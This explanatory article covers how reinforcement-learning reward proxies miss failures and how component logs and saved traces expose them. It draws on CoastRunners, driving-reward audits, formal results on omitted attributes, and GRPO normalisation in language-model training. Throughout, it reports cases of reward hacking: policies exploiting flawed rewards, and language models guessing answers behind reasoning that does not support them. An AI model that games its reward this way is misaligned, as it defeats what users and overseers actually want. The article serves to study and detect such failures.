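# How reward proxies miss failures that matter in deployment, and how saved traces reveal them

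## What are a reward proxy, a reward component and a saved trace?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. Engineers use it to train simulated robots to walk, programs to play video games, and language models to solve mathematics problems. Usually, no program can directly compute what the engineers want, such as a clean office, a comfortable drive, or a sound explanation. They instead write a reward proxy, a computable score that stands in for what they want during training.

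If the proxy leaves out some kind of failure, training can make that failure common while the score keeps rising. An engineer who watches only the score would miss the failure, but it may be obvious in a recording of the system at work.

### Policies, rollouts and returns

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) define it in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a walking robot, the state might be joint angles and speeds, and an action might be target positions for the motors. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

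A rollout, or episode, is one run of the policy on a task from start to finish. At each step, a reward function returns a number called the reward, and the sum of the rewards over the rollout is the return. Two rollouts of the same policy can have different returns because chance affects both the starting state and the choice of actions. Learning algorithms therefore try to raise the expected return, which engineers estimate by averaging the returns of many rollouts.

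Designers seldom build a reward from a single measurement. Knox and colleagues count among the things that matter in driving progress towards the destination, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car. A designer has to put numbers on such things and then combine them into one number. The usual combination is a weighted sum:

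r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ... + wₙrₙ

Each reward component rᵢ is a separately computed term, such as speed or energy use, and wᵢ is its weight. A negative weight turns a component into a penalty. The total return is the sum of r over a whole rollout. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, the total return is also the sum of one subtotal per component.

*Push the Limit* (2026), a paper on sprinting humanoid robots, gives a weight of 5.0 to matching the commanded speed, −5.0 to pushing joints towards their position limits, and −0.00000025 to joint acceleration. The effect of a weight depends on the size of the quantity it multiplies. According to *Rewards*, part of the documentation for the robot-training software mjlab, the acceleration component is a sum of squared accelerations. If that sum came to 100,000 at some step, a weight of −0.00000025 would turn it into a penalty of 0.025.

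Rewards for language models also have components, though often fewer. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives example settings for reproducing R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with two reward components, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. A component can also be a trained model, called a reward model, that scores an answer or a video.

### What designers want, what the reward measures, what training exercises

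It helps to distinguish three things: the result the designers want, which they may never have written down; the quantities the reward measures; and the situations in which training exercises the policy, which are only some of those possible.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Nobody can compute r* in practice, so the gap is a concept rather than a measurement. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward itself into two components, r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a feature that earned approval in the training data but isn't tied to acceptability in deployment, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. If a longer answer pleases raters only because of its length,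 the added length raises s and leaves q unchanged.

In small artificial worlds, researchers can score an agent both on the reward it receives and on what they wanted it to do. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses a separate performance function for the second score. After some tuning, two learning algorithms did quite well on the visible reward, but they did badly on the performance function in the environments built around a faulty reward. Outside such test worlds, researchers generally have no such function to check an agent against.

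The training objective depends on the training situations as well as the reward. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, a study of one simulated humanoid, Bora (2026) writes the objective as an expected return over a distribution of tasks, so changing the tasks changes the objective even if the reward formula stays the same. Bora also uses "proxy" more broadly than usual, for any computable quantity used to guide or evaluate learning in place of a physical target, including the tests that determine when a robot moves on to harder terrain.

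### Four ways for a failure to escape

An office-cleaning robot can serve as an example for all four terms. The robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), but the furniture arithmetic below is only an illustration.

A reward may have no component that measures the failure. Suppose a robot earns reward for cleaning, a vase stands on its shortest path, and knocking the vase over saves time. The reward formula has no term for the vase, so the robot loses no reward for breaking it. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty, but Amodei and colleagues point out that an office holds many things a robot could damage, and listing them all may not be feasible. Knox and colleagues make the general point that an outcome doesn't affect the reward if the reward function leaves it out. There are also formal results on omitted attributes.

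A reward component can also measure a poor stand-in for the goal. Suppose that a cleaner who uses more bleach ordinarily gets more of the office clean. A designer could then reward a cleaning robot for using bleach, which is easy to measure. But the robot could also earn that reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

A component can also measure the right thing but have too small a weight. For example, the robot might earn 1 point for each piece of litter it collects and lose 0.01 for each collision with the furniture. A careful route that collects 40 pieces with 2 collisions then earns 39.98 points, while a reckless route that collects 45 pieces with 60 collisions earns 44.4. The reward favours the reckless route even though it counts collisions. The penalty would have to exceed about 0.086 points per collision for the careful route to score higher.

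Finally, training may never produce the situation in which the failure occurs. A robot trained in offices may be dangerous on a factory floor, however good the reward was. Bora reports that, in simulation, a policy trained with the humanoid's arms fixed fell over when one arm was held out to the side, because the sideways load fell on a hip joint that was already the most heavily loaded. Moving the arms during training and letting the policy observe their positions fixed the problem. The result comes from a single training run, so it shows that this kind of failure can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

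*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) classifies faulty rewards a little differently, into three kinds, with road traffic as its example. In "misweighting", the proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights, for instance too light a penalty on acceleration and hence on carbon emissions. An "ontological" error measures a concept by the wrong quantity, such as average vehicle speed in place of commuting time. A "scope" error measures the right quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets. The scheme doesn't cover missing training situations, since they are not a fault in the reward. It also counts leaving out the political cost of pandemic restrictions as an ontological error, so the boundary between "not measured" and "measured badly" is partly a matter of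 judgment.

### The boat that did not finish the race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a policy trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

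The policy found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove the boat in a wide circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. The policy's average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

Two of the four escapes apply here. Target hits were a poor proxy for racing, and no component measured fires or collisions. DeepMind (2020) later described the points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to the goal. Designers add shaping rewards because the goal alone gives too little guidance early on. Such a reward can change which policy is best, and in CoastRunners the best policy became going in a circle. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a formal example of the same pattern. Its proxy gives a large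 reward at the final goal and a small one at a stepping stone. An agent that goes on to the goal must then stay for a very long time in an ordinary state with little reward, so staying at the stepping stone gives a higher average reward over time.

### When a failure matters

OpenAI called the boat's behaviour harmless and amusing in the context of a video game. A real ferry that drove in circles while on fire would be dangerous, even if its reward function were identical.

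A deployment-relevant failure is behaviour that would count as a failure in real use, whether or not the reward measures it. What counts depends on who will use the system, for what, and who else it affects. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and note that the weight of their interests can differ between regions, even for the same car. Amodei and colleagues also define an accident without referring to the reward, as a case where a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the deployed system produced harmful and unexpected results.

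Suppose a language model is rewarded for a correct final answer and for format. It guesses the right number and surrounds it with reasoning that does not support it. This does no harm to someone who needs only the number, but it misleads a student who is trying to learn the method from the written steps. Both cases earn the same reward, so you can't tell from the reward which one is a failure. Somebody has to judge that from how the answer is used. As of 2021, Knox and colleagues had found no research on ways to measure how well a scoring function matches the interests of the people concerned.

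### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

A shortcut is behaviour that earns reward without achieving what the reward was meant to stand for, and reward hacking is learning shortcuts by optimising a flawed reward. Amodei and colleagues named reward hacking as one of five practical research problems in 2016. They traced it to several sources, including imperfect sensors (a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes) and Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They used the bleach example to illustrate Goodhart's law. They classed the vase example as a separate problem, negative side effects, and the factory floor example as another, distributional shift, so their "reward hacking" covers only some of the failures a reward can miss. Wang and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to language models. They say that a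 high proxy score goes together with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator. On those outputs, surface features such as length or a confident tone can dominate the score.

### Component records and traces

Training software commonly records each reward component separately, which shows where the reward came from. mjlab logs each term's sum over an episode, divided by the episode's duration so that long and short episodes are comparable. For language models, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* logs the mean and spread of every reward function, along with the overall weighted reward.

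A saved trace records what happened in a rollout, as video, states and actions, or text and tool calls. For the boat, a component record could have contained only target hits, which a fast, clean lap would also have produced. The video showed the lagoon, the fires and the wrong-way driving. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a proxy loses information by mapping many different behaviours to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

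How much a component record reveals about a failure depends on how the reward proxy missed it. The reckless cleaning robot's 60 collisions are visible in the log to anyone who checks more than the total. The bleach appears as a large subtotal that looks healthy, and only the trace shows it going down the drain. The broken vase has no entry because no component measures it, so it can be seen only in the trace. A real example of this last kind is Bora's humanoid, whose waist joint stayed at its mechanical limit throughout while every logged statistic improved.

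Even then, the trace must contain the relevant information. A camera in the corridor will not show the vase, and a transcript without the tool calls will not show which files a language model changed. Office recordings, however many there are, will not show how the robot behaves in a factory. Somebody has to run the policy in a factory, or in a simulation of one, and save those traces too. Behaviour also changes during training, so it matters which version of the policy produced a recording. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the policy at particular points in training, from which they can make new rollouts later.

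A trace on its own shows behavior but not the reward it earned. A viewer who sees only the video of the boat going in circles might mistake the circling for incompetence that more training could fix. Counting the hits alongside the video shows that the circling earned the reward, so more training would probably entrench it. In a component audit, someone examines saved traces alongside the value that each reward component gave them.

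## How does a failure get left out of a reward, and what does training then do to it?

People leave many failures out of a reward while designing it, before training starts. Research on self-driving cars shows in detail how this happens. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten closely, usually writing to the authors to find out exactly what the reward was.

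### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for common faults in a reward function. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 |
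| Preference order | A worse drive that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour that trained policies repeat and the reward encourages | No catastrophic case, one milder one |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that people care about but no component measures | No count |
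| Redundant attribute | Two components that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | A designer who adjusts the reward until the policy looks right | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the problem, such as the time step | 9 of 10 |

The reward functions in the 13 papers that failed the first check rewarded behaviours that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, not changing lanes, or steering straight. All of these heuristics have exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

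Knox and colleagues distinguish such heuristics from outcomes that people want for their own sake. Suppose a reward counts both fuel and collisions, with the right weights. A policy that burns extra fuel to avoid a crash then scores higher, as it should. But nobody wants a car to be centered in its lane for its own sake, and a policy can gain reward for staying centered while the drive as a whole gets worse. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, including eight of the 13, and none of those eight described which rewards were heuristics and which were the real aim.

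Even a small reward for a heuristic can lead to very bad results in some environments. In the stepping-stone example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the stepping stone has a true reward of −1, so an agent that stays there gets the worst possible average result. The proof covers only this three-state example, though its authors expect the problem to be more general.

### A crash that outscores a parked car

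For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two drives that nobody would have trouble ranking. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, was:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in the share of the car on the sidewalk and in the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h, and a crash that destroys the car after it moves entirely into the opposite lane. The crashed car earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage, for a total of about 501, while the parked car earns 0.

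This reward includes a collision penalty, but destroying the car subtracts only as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress adds. The weight on damage would have to be about 25 million times larger before the parked car earned the higher reward.

Seven of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison ranked the crash first. Six of eight is a fairer count, because one of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A trained policy won't necessarily crash, since a complete drive in CARLA earns 1,003, more than either alternative. The faulty ordering matters when the policy can't yet drive reliably, or when it can make more progress by taking more risk.

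The third check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. One of the two remaining rewards was for getting through intersections. It gave 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A car that waits until the 20-second limit gets −1. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful turn takes 4 seconds, which gives 0.8, and that a crash happens halfway through, which gives −10.1. They then looked for the probability of success p at which driving and waiting have the same expected return:

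−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

Driving scores higher than waiting once p exceeds about 0.835, or about five successful turns for each crash. Since each turn covers only about 20 metres, this comes to one collision every 0.11 km. Knox and colleagues compared such figures with estimated crash rates for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

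One argument for mild collision penalties is that if the penalty for crashing is too large, a policy that can't drive yet may learn to stay still and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a reasonably competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true weight as the driving improves.

All these figures depend on assumed routes and speeds. They also leave out discounting (giving later rewards less weight), which nearly all the papers used in training. Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions would give the same qualitative results. The 19 papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the counts don't describe the rewards of 2026.

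### Outcomes that no component measures

Knox and colleagues use passenger comfort as their example of a missing attribute. If a reward increases with progress but doesn't account for comfort, the trained car may accelerate hard and jerk about, because neither lowers its reward. Of the ten rewards they set out in detail, only one has a component that directly penalises acceleration. The intersection reward measures only time, collisions and arrival.

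Forgetfulness is only part of the explanation. Knox and colleagues tried to write three components themselves and found each one difficult:

- Passengers can be frightened when a driver brakes late, even if the car was never in danger, so a measure of safety misses part of their experience. Asking them after every ride may be too disruptive, and their answers may be biased.
- The penalties for breaking the law include fines, lost time and prison, which have no common unit.
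- Progress seems easy to measure as the share of the route completed. But a taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the other half before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

They suggest money as a common unit. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A common unit would make components easier to combine, but somebody still has to think of each outcome and find a way to measure it.

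### What optimisation does to a missing attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) showed that, under some conditions, optimising a reward that has no component for an outcome will push that outcome down rather than leave it to chance.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and a utility function U(s), which represents how well off people are, increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute because raising any of them uses resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives a robot a proxy that increases with each of J attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the others. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum.

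**Theorem 1.** If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a missing attribute is still above its minimum in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does count. This would increase the proxy, so the final state wasn't the best one for the proxy.

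Suppose a car has just two attributes, progress x and passenger comfort y. Neither can be negative, and their sum can't exceed 10. The true utility is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, but the proxy is x alone.

| Progress x (the proxy) | Comfort y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises at every step. True utility rises at first, because the car was initially making too little progress, and then falls below its starting value. Someone who checked the policy halfway through would have found a real improvement.

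Theorem 1 doesn't imply that the final state is bad, since people might care little about the lost attribute. Theorem 2 is about the size of the loss.

**Theorem 2.** For any utility level u, however low, any increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute, optimising the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to u or below if that attribute's minimum is low enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every u, the set of feasible states with true utility at least u is compact (here, closed and bounded).

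To see why the set has to be bounded, suppose that progress and comfort can both fall without limit, and that true utility is their sum, which can't exceed 10. The robot can exchange comfort for progress one for one forever while utility stays at 10. The acceptable states form an endless strip, and the robot can travel along it without ever doing harm. Now suppose instead that each extra unit of progress is worth less than the last, tending to zero, while each lost unit of comfort hurts at least as much as the last. Eventually each exchange lowers utility, and by more than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the set is bounded if the value of each attribute per unit of resources never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to zero. They also assume that utility and the constraint are each sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and that the resources needed for another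 unit never approach zero.

The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. People care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes these two, true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers measure.

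### When leaving something out does no harm

The theorems assume that every attribute uses resources. If comfort uses none, perhaps because it depends only on the seats, then making the seats worse would not help the car go faster, and the proof fails at the step where lowering a missing attribute frees resources. Optimisation then has no systematic effect on comfort, but it doesn't protect comfort either. Whether an attribute uses resources can also depend on what the policy has learned. For example, keeping the office vase intact uses none of the cleaning robot's resources until the robot finds the shorter path that goes through the vase.

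The model also excludes attributes that rise and fall together, because it allows any combination within the constraint. Pan and colleagues found such attributes in Riverraid, a video game about flying a plane along a river. Their proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and for shooting as little as possible, and they used the game score as the true reward. Larger neural networks shot less but flew better and survived longer. They earned points by passing checkpoints, so the score rose with the proxy. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of a level while the game continued. This earned a high proxy reward without any flying, so the link between survival and the score depended on how the plane survived.

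The harm from leaving an attribute out of a reward also depends on how low that attribute can go. A car's ride can only get as uncomfortable as the car physically allows, and if passengers can tolerate that, the loss is tolerable. Bora's humanoid, whose waist joint rests against a mechanical limit, looks like a physical example of an attribute at its minimum, though that minimum may or may not be tolerable.

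Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove two positive results under extra assumptions about smoothness and diminishing returns. First, if the robot can hold every missing attribute constant and the proxy values the others correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of the missing attributes. Second, suppose the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, and the robot gives up a missing attribute only when that helps it raise one in the proxy. Improving the proxy then improves true utility as long as the world stays close to its starting state. Once the world moves further away, the designer has to choose the attributes again, so a reward that works well early in training may need changing later.

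### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy can never mislead. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no pair of policies allows this, the two rewards are unhackable. A pair that ties under either reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

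One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms, so it can't outweigh either one. But if the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

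The first proxy also shows why Theorem 1 alone doesn't establish harm. Suppose the robot has time for only two rooms. It cleans the attic and the bedroom, and does as little cleaning as possible in the kitchen. The owner still gets 2, the most any two rooms could provide.

Such safe omissions exist because the robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that safe omissions disappear when policies can vary continuously. If the set of policies includes every small variation around some policy, then an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one reward gives every policy the same return. This holds for the set of all randomized policies. It also holds for the set of all policies whose proxy return is within some margin of the best, so ignoring the bad policies doesn't bring safe omissions back.

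The reason is that a policy's expected return is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. Each expected count is multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, and the results are added up. If two reward functions weight outcomes in different proportions, some exchange between outcomes raises return under one and lowers it under the other. Suppose the true reward gives progress and comfort a weight of 1 each, while the proxy gives progress 1 and comfort 0.9. A small change that gains 1 unit of progress and loses 1.05 units of comfort raises the proxy return by 0.055 and lowers the true return by 0.05. If policies can vary in every direction, some policy makes this exchange.

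Skalse and colleagues concluded that, for a finite set of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this theorem. The original required only two policies with different visit counts, but if there are just two policies, any reward that distinguishes them ranks them either exactly as the true reward does or in reverse. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. The paper also extends the theory to errors in a learned model of the environment, where the impossibility result still holds but the guarantee for finite sets does not.

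Calling a proxy hackable is a much weaker claim than saying it has been hacked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that harm will occur, given their assumptions about resources. Skalse and colleagues assume much less about the environment, but prove only that a harmful change exists among the possible policies, and training may never find it. Their definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Such policies are no cause for concern, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict".

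### What more capable agents did with faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues tested how often training finds the harmful change. They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy and scored the results on a true reward they defined themselves. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a particular size.

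True reward fell more often when a proxy missed or mismeasured an outcome than when it gave outcomes the wrong weights. It fell for three of the four proxies that measured a concept by the wrong quantity, for the one that monitored too small an area, and for one of the four with wrong weights. Nine hand-built cases are too few to establish a general ranking, though. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying showed no drop in true reward when network size was varied, but its true reward eventually fell with longer training.

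Three of the cases show what the policies actually did:

- On a highway with an entry ramp, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles and the true aim was a short commute. Smaller networks merged their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose, because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.
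- In the pandemic task, the proxy counted health and economic costs but no political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the restrictions came when the public could see little sign of infection, and Pan and colleagues' true reward treated that as politically costly.
- The insulin proxy measured health risk and ignored expense. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who needs the cheapest plan, and a wealthier patient might see no failure here.

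The sudden drops are a problem for monitoring because results from smaller networks gave little warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies by running them and comparing their choices of action with a trusted policy's. They tested three main detectors on five sets of policies. Each failed on at least one set, with a less than 60 per cent chance of giving a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

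These experiments show that a policy can be capable enough to exploit an omission in the reward that did no harm at a smaller scale. They date from 2022 and were run entirely in simulators, so they don't establish that greater capability makes reward hacking worse in current systems.

### Why a good correlation is not enough

Designers can't rule out reward hacking by checking that the proxy and the true reward go up and down together. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two using 30 rollouts for each policy. It was positive in three of the four environments they examined, yet reward hacking still occurred in some of those three.

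*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds on this observation with a definition that starts from a reference policy, such as one already in use. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The newer definition concerns a policy that optimisation would produce, and it tolerates disagreements between the proxy and the true reward that leave people no worse off than before.

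Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a lower bound on the improvement in true return over the reference policy:

improvement ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy. χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. Both rewards are in units of their own standard deviations under the reference policy.

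Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy gains 1 unit of proxy reward. If χ² is 2, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the true return must have improved. If χ² is 5, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4. The true return may then have fallen, despite the same proxy gain and correlation, because the policy has moved further from familiar behaviour.

The bound holds only if the new policy stays within the states and actions the reference policy visits. Outside them, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be. If the reference policy for the boat race drove ordinary laps, points and progress might correlate well over those laps, but the correlation would not cover circling in the lagoon, where the reference policy never went.

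## Why can the total return hide a failure, and how can it be taken apart?

An engineer who watches only the total return can miss a failure even if one of the reward's components measures it. Training software adds up the components of each rollout and averages the totals over many rollouts. For language models, it often also rescales the totals before using them to update the policy. Each step loses information about what went wrong.

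### A gain in one component can pay for a loss in another

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on competition mathematics with two reward components. A response earned 1 for a correct final answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. The table shows the results of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on AIME, a difficult American school competition, before and after training with a standard algorithm. The last row is the sum of the two components.

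| Result on AIME | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.7% | 54.6% |
| Responses within the limit | 28.7% | 97.5% |
| Average total reward | 0.92 | 1.52 |

The total rose by almost two thirds while the model solved fewer problems. The same total may suit someone who pays by the token but not someone who needs the answers.

In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to lay out presentation slides. The four reward components measured slide shape, empty space, collisions between elements and visual balance. In a version without their usual scaling of the components, the average total rose from 2.94 to 3.21 out of 4. The share of slides with the right shape rose from 36 to 77 per cent, and balance improved. But the measure of excess empty space worsened from 0.059 to 0.068, and the collision score from 0.126 to 0.144. Plotting the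 four components separately would show both losses.

### An average can bury a rare failure

Suppose a robot completes 1,000 rollouts with a return of 10 each. After more training, 999 rollouts return 10.2, but in the last one the robot falls down a staircase and the return is −100. The average return still rises from 10 to 10.09. Logging each reward component separately helps less here than it did with the sum, because a staircase penalty of −110 in one rollout averages to only −0.11 across all 1,000.

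Similarly, in one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the average length reward stayed almost perfect even though the longest response in each batch grew sharply after about 400 training steps. Few responses broke the limit, so the average barely moved. The length reward was also all-or-nothing, so a response lost one point whether it ran over by 1 token or by 4,000. They also recorded the maximum length, which showed the growth. Averages over a robot's joints, or over all the videos used to test a reward model, can hide a failure in the same way. An engineer can guard against this by logging the worst values beside the mean and saving the traces of the rollouts that produced them.

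### Normalisation discards the mix of components

Many language models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each answer a total reward. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (total reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO uses the group average as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward.

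Suppose two reward components give four answers the scores (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The totals are 2, 2, 0 and 0, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the first two answers get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. If the answers are programs and the second component checks that they are safe to run, training pushes equally hard towards the first answer, which is unsafe, and the second, which is safe.

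Adding the component rewards is enough to cause that tie, but dividing by the standard deviation loses further information. Liu and colleagues consider groups of two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail checks. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. So when the other answer fails both checks, an answer that passes both gets the same advantage as an answer that passes only one.

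Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each component within the group before adding the results, then rescales the sums over the whole batch of questions. Before that rescaling, the sums for the four answers above are 0.93, 2.03, −1.48 and −1.48. The (1, 1) answer now gets more than twice as much as the (2, 0) answer because it is the only one to score on the second component. Whether it deserves more depends on what the components measure.

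GDPO doesn't remove every tie. If two answers out of three pass only the first check and the third passes only the second, each answer's normalised values for the two components are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero. Liu and colleagues give this as a case where their method produces nonzero advantages, but only the separate component values are nonzero.

### The component with the largest spread dominates

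Pan and colleagues show in *AeSlides* that GRPO also gives the components unequal weights that no designer chose. An answer's distance from the group's average total is the sum of its distances from the average on each component. Multiplying and dividing each distance by that component's own standard deviation, σₖ, gives:

advantage = (σ₁/σ)z₁ + (σ₂/σ)z₂ + ... + (σₙ/σ)zₙ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the totals, and zₖ is how many standard deviations the answer lies above the group average on component k. A component's effective weight is therefore proportional to its spread within the group.

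If four components are uncorrelated, and one has a standard deviation of 3 while the others have 1, the standard deviation of the total is √12, or about 3.46. The first component then gets a weight of 0.87 and each of the others gets 0.29. In simulations with four components and groups of eight answers, having about three times the spread of the others was enough for one component to dominate the advantage.

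A component's spread may not match its importance. If all eight answers to a question contain the same serious error, they all receive the same penalty for it, so the component that penalises it has no spread. GRPO then doesn't push the model away from the error, however large the penalty is.

The weights in the reward formula also do not always predict what training will emphasise. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 for one model, the share of AIME responses over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They think the smaller reductions had little effect because the length reward is much easier to get than the correctness reward.

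### Does separate normalisation help?

The evidence for GDPO is favourable but mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call outside programs and found that GDPO gave higher average accuracy than GRPO (32.8 per cent against 30.2) and more correct formatting (80.7 per cent against 76.3), averaged over five runs. On AIME, however, training lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy from 63.7 per cent to 56.9 with GDPO and 54.6 with GRPO. On two of the other four mathematics tests, this model was slightly more accurate with GRPO than with GDPO.

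In the slide experiments, adding GDPO improved slide shape and reduced collisions, but empty space and balance became very slightly worse. GDPO therefore changed the trade-offs between the components without removing them. Human raters preferred the result, giving it an average score of 3.56 against 3.44.

Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO reached 29.3 per cent average accuracy in the program-calling task, only about one point below the ordinary version, but none of its outputs had the correct format. Someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the format failure.

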